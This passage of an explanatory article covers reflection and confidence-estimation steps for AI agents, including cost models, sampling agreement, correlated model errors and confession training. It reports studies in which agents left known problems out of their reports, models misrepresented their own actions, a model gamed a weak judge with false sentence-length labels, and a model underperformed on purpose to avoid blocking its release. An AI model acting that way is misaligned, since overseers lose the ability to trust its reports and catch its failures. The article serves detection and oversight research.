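The researchers also found a pattern in the model's activations that identified deception with 89% accuracy. When they strengthened the pattern, the model deceived 40% of the time without being prompted to. The pattern might eventually help developers detect lies, though it has the same practical limits as the probes for rationalization.

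The experiments show that a model can get the facts right in its reasoning and still answer dishonestly. Because they compare different prompts rather than the same model with and without reasoning, they don't establish that reasoning causes deception. The threat is also close to an instruction to lie, and a model may treat the whole scene as fiction, as critics of the MASK benchmark have argued.

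Epoch AI's research test offers more natural evidence, since nobody had threatened the agents or told them to play a role. Transcripts show that two agents recognised a problem but left it out of their reports or barely mentioned it. To find out whether reflection makes such omissions more or less common, researchers would have to give agents the same finished job and vary only how long they could think before writing the report.

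### Selfish choices in economic games

In some other experiments, reasoning made models more selfish. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a *public goods game*, in which four players each decide whether to keep their points or put them into a common project. The game doubles the points in the project and divides them equally among all four.

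Suppose each player starts with 100 points. If all four contribute, each ends with 200. If nobody does, each keeps 100. But if three contribute and one doesn't, everyone gets 150 from the project, so the one who kept the points ends with 250. Whatever the others do, a player earns 50 points more by keeping the points, but if all the players reason this way, each ends with 100 instead of 200.

Li and Shirado compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones over 100 games each.

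| Models, without and with reasoning | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses one model with its thinking mode on or off. Claude also changed the least. In the other three families, the two models were trained differently, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

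Prompting GPT-4o to deliberate also made it contribute much less often. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it worked through 15 steps. When it reconsidered its first decision, its contribution rate fell by about 58%. The model generated the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to make sure that the choice served its own interest. The steps may therefore have directed it towards selfishness as well as giving it more time to think.

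Over repeated rounds, selfishness left everyone worse off. After ten rounds, models in groups of four GPT-4os had earned an average of 3,932 points each, compared with 740 in groups of four o1s. In mixed groups, o1 at first earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but GPT-4o then began to contribute less too.

Keeping one's points in this game isn't lying, because the player makes no claim and could openly say they kept the points. A model can also be generous and dishonest at the same time, as when Gemma recommended a lie that would protect a child. So these results don't contradict those of Yuan and colleagues, who measured a different kind of choice.

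They do suggest a risk that the dilemmas may have missed. If reasoning leads a model to give more weight to its own payoff, it might also lead the model to lie when lying increases that payoff. Neither study tested this, but a slightly modified game could. Each player would privately decide whether to contribute, then tell the others what it had done and earn a reward for convincing them that it had contributed. Researchers could then count selfish choices and false reports separately.

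Li and Shirado compare their results with a well-known 2012 finding that people who decide quickly are more generous, which is also in doubt. Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment under a plan fixed in advance. When they excluded everyone who broke the time limits, as the original researchers had, people under time pressure contributed about 10 percentage points more. But people who answer in time may differ from those who don't. Taking this into account, the researchers concluded that the results were consistent with time pressure having no effect on cooperation. One of the two model studies therefore describes models as unlike people and the other describes them as like people, but both compare models with a disputed human finding.

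### Longer reasoning under an instruction to lie

A meta-analysis of 114 studies, cited in a 2025 review by Shalvi and colleagues, found that people take longer to answer when told to lie than when told to be truthful. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) looks for a similar effect in three reasoning models. The models answered 210 multiple-choice questions while playing a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who speaks without caring what is true.

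All three models reasoned longer as liars than as truth-tellers. On average, the liar's reasoning was about 1.1 times as long for a small Gemma 4 model, twice as long for GPT-OSS-120B and three times as long for a small Qwen3.5 model. Gemma skipped its reasoning for 28% of its answers as a truth-teller and 6% as a liar.

This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes models choose honesty more often. They varied how much the model wrote and measured what it chose, whereas in this experiment the prompt specified whether the model should lie, and the researchers measured how much it then wrote.

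Lying also took more steps than telling the truth. Both required finding the right answer, but a liar then had to rule it out and choose one of three wrong ones. Some of the models' reasoning went into these extra steps, including deciding which wrong answer would be most convincing. The models also reasoned about what their role required, and sometimes about whether the instruction to lie was a test of their safety training.

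Long reasoning isn't specific to lying. Models playing the indifferent role wrote about as much reasoning as those playing the liar, or more. Morales and colleagues had predicted that the indifferent role would need the least reasoning, since someone who doesn't care about the truth needn't work it out. GPT-OSS-120B still gave the right answer 76% of the time in this role, but its reasoning was about twice as long as when it played the truth-teller. A confusing instruction may be enough to produce the extra length.

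An operator therefore can't treat a long reasoning record as a sign of a lie. The researchers compared averages over the same questions and haven't tested whether length can identify individual lies. In real use, an agent's tasks vary in difficulty, which also changes how much it writes.

Morales and colleagues cite a result closer to an agent's own work. Taylor and Bergen found that four models wrote longer reasoning when they misrepresented their own actions, although nobody had told them to deceive. Lying may have required more reasoning, or the longer reasoning may have led the models to lie. Harder situations may also have both required more reasoning and given the models more to hide.

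## Choosing and building a reflection step

A reflection step is worth building only if it could change what somebody does. Before writing a prompt, a designer should name the decision the step will inform, such as whether to ship a patch, and estimate how much money a better decision would save or how much harm it would prevent.

### What the step could change

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches. Of these, 40 each have a 60% chance of being right, and the other 60 each have a 10% chance. Shipping a bad patch costs 100. A human review costs 50 and catches every fault.

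Without a reflection step, the operator can't tell the two groups apart. A patch has a 30% chance of being right on average, so shipping it costs 70 in expectation. It is cheaper to review all 100, for a total of 5,000. A step that separated the groups perfectly would let the operator ship the better 40, at an expected cost of 40 each, and review the other 60:

40 × 40 + 60 × 50 = 4,600

The step saves 400, so it is worth at most 4 per patch, minus the cost of running it. If a review costs only 20, the operator should review every patch in both groups with or without the step, so the step is worth nothing.

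If a bad patch costs L and a review costs r, shipping is cheaper when the patch's chance of being right is above 1 − r/L. The step matters only if that threshold is between 10% and 60%, which here means the review costs between 40 and 90.

| Cost of a review | Total without the step | Total with the step | Saving per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 4,600 | 4 |
| 70 | 7,000 | 5,800 | 12 |
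| 95 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 0 |

These savings assume that the operator knows the real chances. Step B separated the same two groups in the earlier scoring example, but the agent stated their chances as 80% and 40% instead of 60% and 10%. When a review costs 70, the threshold is 30%, so an operator who believes the 40% figure ships everything and pays 7,000, which eliminates the saving.

The example's AUROC of 0.79 is also an optimistic figure for how well a step can separate good patches from bad ones. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, no review of finished patches scored above 0.64.

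### Computation, evidence or willingness to report

The next step is to find out why the agent currently gets the decision wrong. It may not have thought the decision through, in which case more reasoning can help. It may lack evidence, such as a test result or a document, in which case it needs a tool more than extra reasoning time. Search helped far more than longer reasoning when it could find the answer itself. Or the agent may have everything it needs and still leave the problem out of its report.

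Asking the agent directly about the problem helps identify the last case. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol logs in which an agent had run a query and then sent a broader one that never returned. Each log ended with a question that only the broader query could answer. When Rocchia asked whether any data was missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs. But when it just answered the question in the log, it used the first query's results without mentioning the problem in 73 of 100 cases. Adding "Be honest in your response" cut the omissions to 9, although 83 answers still relied on those results, now with a caveat.

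Rocchia also asked the model to attach a structured record to its answer, with a section for anything unresolved. This time, in 70 of 100 cases, the model mentioned the missing data in neither the answer nor the record. In the other 30 it mentioned the missing data in both, so the record never gave readers a warning that the answer lacked.

These results come from one model at low reasoning effort, with one kind of fault, and Rocchia wrote the template for the record. All 110 logs in the direct test had missing data, so a model that always answered yes would have scored just as well. Even so, the results suggest that a specific question can uncover a problem that a general request to list problems does not. A designer can add specific questions about the failures that matter most, such as "Did every query return?", and try them on clean logs to count false alarms.

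### A separate report rewarded only for honesty

A developer who can train the model can teach it to write a second output, a *confession*, after its main answer, as OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, reports whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

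During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for the admission. Nobody needs to know in advance whether the answer broke an instruction.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that the model won't learn to fool the confession judge too. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so trying to trick them earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but an honest confession is easy to make and check, because the model only has to point to the trick. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, honesty earns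 more reward than lying.

OpenAI tested this argument by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking with a weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge, which counted poorly, often accepted these false labels. As training continued, the judge missed more of these failures in the main answers. The same judge also graded the confessions, but they became more accurate, until they reported nearly every failure.

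Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all answers, so the share of failures it hid depends on how often it misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

According to OpenAI, most of the missed failures came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confessions can therefore make an agent more willing to report failures, but they don't give it evidence that it has failed. An agent that wrongly believes its patch works won't report a problem with it.

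It is also uncertain how much of the improvement is a gain in honesty. Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often listed the misbehaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. Before training, the model already confessed fairly well, and its developers found no deliberate omissions among its mistakes, so training may mostly have made it more thorough.

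Results seemed to get worse on one test, where the prompt gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose by warning that a score above 50% would prevent its release. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%.

It isn't clear that confessions can replace reading the written reasoning either. In many of the tests by Barak's group, a second model that looked for hidden influences did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some it did better. Many of those tests looked at whether a hint influenced the model, which doesn't necessarily mean the model broke an instruction. A confession also follows a fixed format, so it may leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

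*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore can't make the main answers worse. The paper also cites work in which models that had learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions later admitted hidden objectives in other tests.

Most designers can't train a model in any of these ways, but they can ask the agent specific questions about its work after it finishes and have someone compare its report with the log. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* lists what to look for: claims the agent never checked, errors in the tool output that the summary leaves out, and reported work that the log shows never happened.

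### Choosing the reviewer and the question

The reviewer should see the evidence the decision depends on, but not text that only argues for approval. For a patch, the reviewer should see the task, the code and the test results, but not the agent's own description of "a complete fix". If the same model has to review its own answer, presenting the answer as someone else's lowers the model's confidence in it, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

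The question in a reflection prompt should match the decision it informs. An operator deciding whether to ship a patch needs the probability that it passes hidden tests, which is different from whether the code looks sensible. A prompt to find bugs lowers the estimated probability of success for every model tested on finished patches, but it may improve only some models' ability to tell passing patches from failing ones.

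In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, asking for bugs also made the three models agree less often. They made the same prediction for 44% of the tasks with the bug-finding prompt, far less often than when they gave estimates before the work. Of these shared predictions, 38% were right, up from 13% before the work. Some of that gain came from the prompt making every model more pessimistic, since most patches failed.

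### Agreement among sampled answers

A designer can also measure confidence without asking the model to judge its answer at all. The system asks the same question several times in separate sessions and counts how many answers match the most common one:

agreement = (number of samples giving the most common answer) / (number of samples)

If eight of ten samples give the same date, agreement is 80%. A model that is guessing often gives different answers across samples, so disagreement is a sign of uncertainty even when every answer is worded confidently.

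One drawback is the amount of computation, which *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) estimates at about ten times that of a single answer. Such methods also need a way to decide whether two answers match. That is easy for dates and multiple-choice options, but two correct patches may share hardly any code, so a designer would have to compare what the patches do on the same inputs.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and a simple average of the two in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. For stated confidence with several samples, they averaged the confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer. The table shows the average AUROC.

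| Signal | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both, 2 samples | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Combining agreement and confidence across two samples worked better than using either signal alone across eight. Suppose two samples give the same answer, with confidences of 90% and 80%. Agreement is 100% and average confidence is 85%, so the combined score, their average, is 92.5%. If the samples give different answers, agreement is 50%. The system then picks one answer at random, and if that answer came with 90% confidence, the combined score is 70%. These scores rank answers usefully but aren't calibrated probabilities, so they still need correcting.

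Agreement was sometimes the stronger signal. With two samples, it beat stated confidence slightly on law questions (0.61 against 0.59) and by much more on AIME mathematics problems (0.83 against 0.67), although there were only 60 of the latter. It also did better in the earlier experiment by Ghosh's group, whose small models stated high confidence almost regardless of the question. Del and colleagues found agreement much less informative when one of their models reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly, possibly because a single long run already covers alternatives that would otherwise appear as disagreement between samples.

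A sensible starting point for a reasoning model is two samples, with a stated confidence for each. A designer who wants more samples can stop early when the answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a simulation in which such a rule used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with the same error rate.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

Agreement across sessions doesn't show that an answer is correct when the model has learned something false, because the model will repeat the mistake each time. In Ding's experiment, 53 people on a graduate computing course drew 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA's science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often but were slightly more accurate.

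Some of the agreement between samples came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on only 35%. A designer who samples multiple-choice answers should therefore shuffle the options between samples.

These were not reasoning models, and some of the questions may have had a wrong answer key. But a smaller test on newer Claude models, which do reason, had similar results. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Sonnet 4.6 had a 20% error rate at that level of agreement.

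*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all of 15 extra samples from errors that varied. On science questions, a measure based on agreement distinguished Llama 3.1 8B's varying errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.88. For its repeated errors, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so errors that agreement can't detect may make up a larger share of the total as models grow.

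### Whether a second model would catch it

One remedy is to ask a different model. Tan and colleagues found that this helps. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error only 9.6% of the time. Other studies seem to contradict this. In a test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models often agree when both are wrong, especially when both are accurate overall.

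Much of the conflict arises because the researchers counted different things. Suppose model A gets 100 questions wrong. Model B gets 60 of them right, makes the same mistake on 30, and makes a different mistake on 10. When both are wrong, they agree 75% of the time (30 of 40), yet B disagrees with 70 of A's 100 errors. A second model's disagreement can therefore be a good warning even if its agreement is poor evidence that an answer is right.

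Adding more models brings less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The nine judges' unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never be unanimously wrong. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error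 correlation of 0.77 among three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

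p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In the experiment, which read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by about 0.1. But the rate of shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activations and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A designer choosing a second model should therefore consider its accuracy on the task before considering who made it.

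Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test for shared errors that needs no answer key. The tester asks each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The test finds only contradictions, so it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A high count of shared contradictions is therefore a clear warning, but a count of zero is only weak evidence that the models don't share errors.

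### Correcting the estimates and deciding whether to keep the step

The designer should correct the estimates, whatever their source, using outcomes from held-out tasks of the same kind as the agent's real work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* cites evidence that calibration doesn't carry over from one family of tasks to another, so a team whose agent both fixes bugs and writes database queries needs outcomes for each.

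Outcomes are harder to collect once the step is in use, because nobody reviews the patches it approves. Reviewing a small random sample of those patches keeps the record of outcomes current. In the opening example, reviewing 4 of the 40 shipped patches costs 200 and avoids an expected loss of 160, so the audit reduces the step's savings from 400 to 360.

Before testing a reflection step, the designer should decide what result would justify dropping it. If the corrected estimates lead to the same decisions with and without the step, it uses extra compute for no benefit. A step that rewrites answers must also do better than a plain second attempt. The designer should repeat both comparisons when the underlying model changes.

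| Warning sign | Test |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts differently because of the step | Count the decisions that change when the step is removed, and price them |
| Estimates fall, but equally for good and bad work | Compare AUROC and corrected Brier scores with and without the step |
| The agent grows surer of wrong answers as it reasons longer | Run two effort settings and compare average confidence in wrong answers |
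| The reviewer approves almost everything | Plant known faults and count how many it finds |
| The final report mentions no problems | Compare it with the log, and ask directly about unfinished calls and tests that never ran |
| Samples nearly always agree | Shuffle the options and check the error rate among unanimous answers |
| Two models nearly always agree | Ask both about a claim and its opposite in separate sessions |
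| The correction worked last quarter | Recheck it on a random sample of recent approvals |
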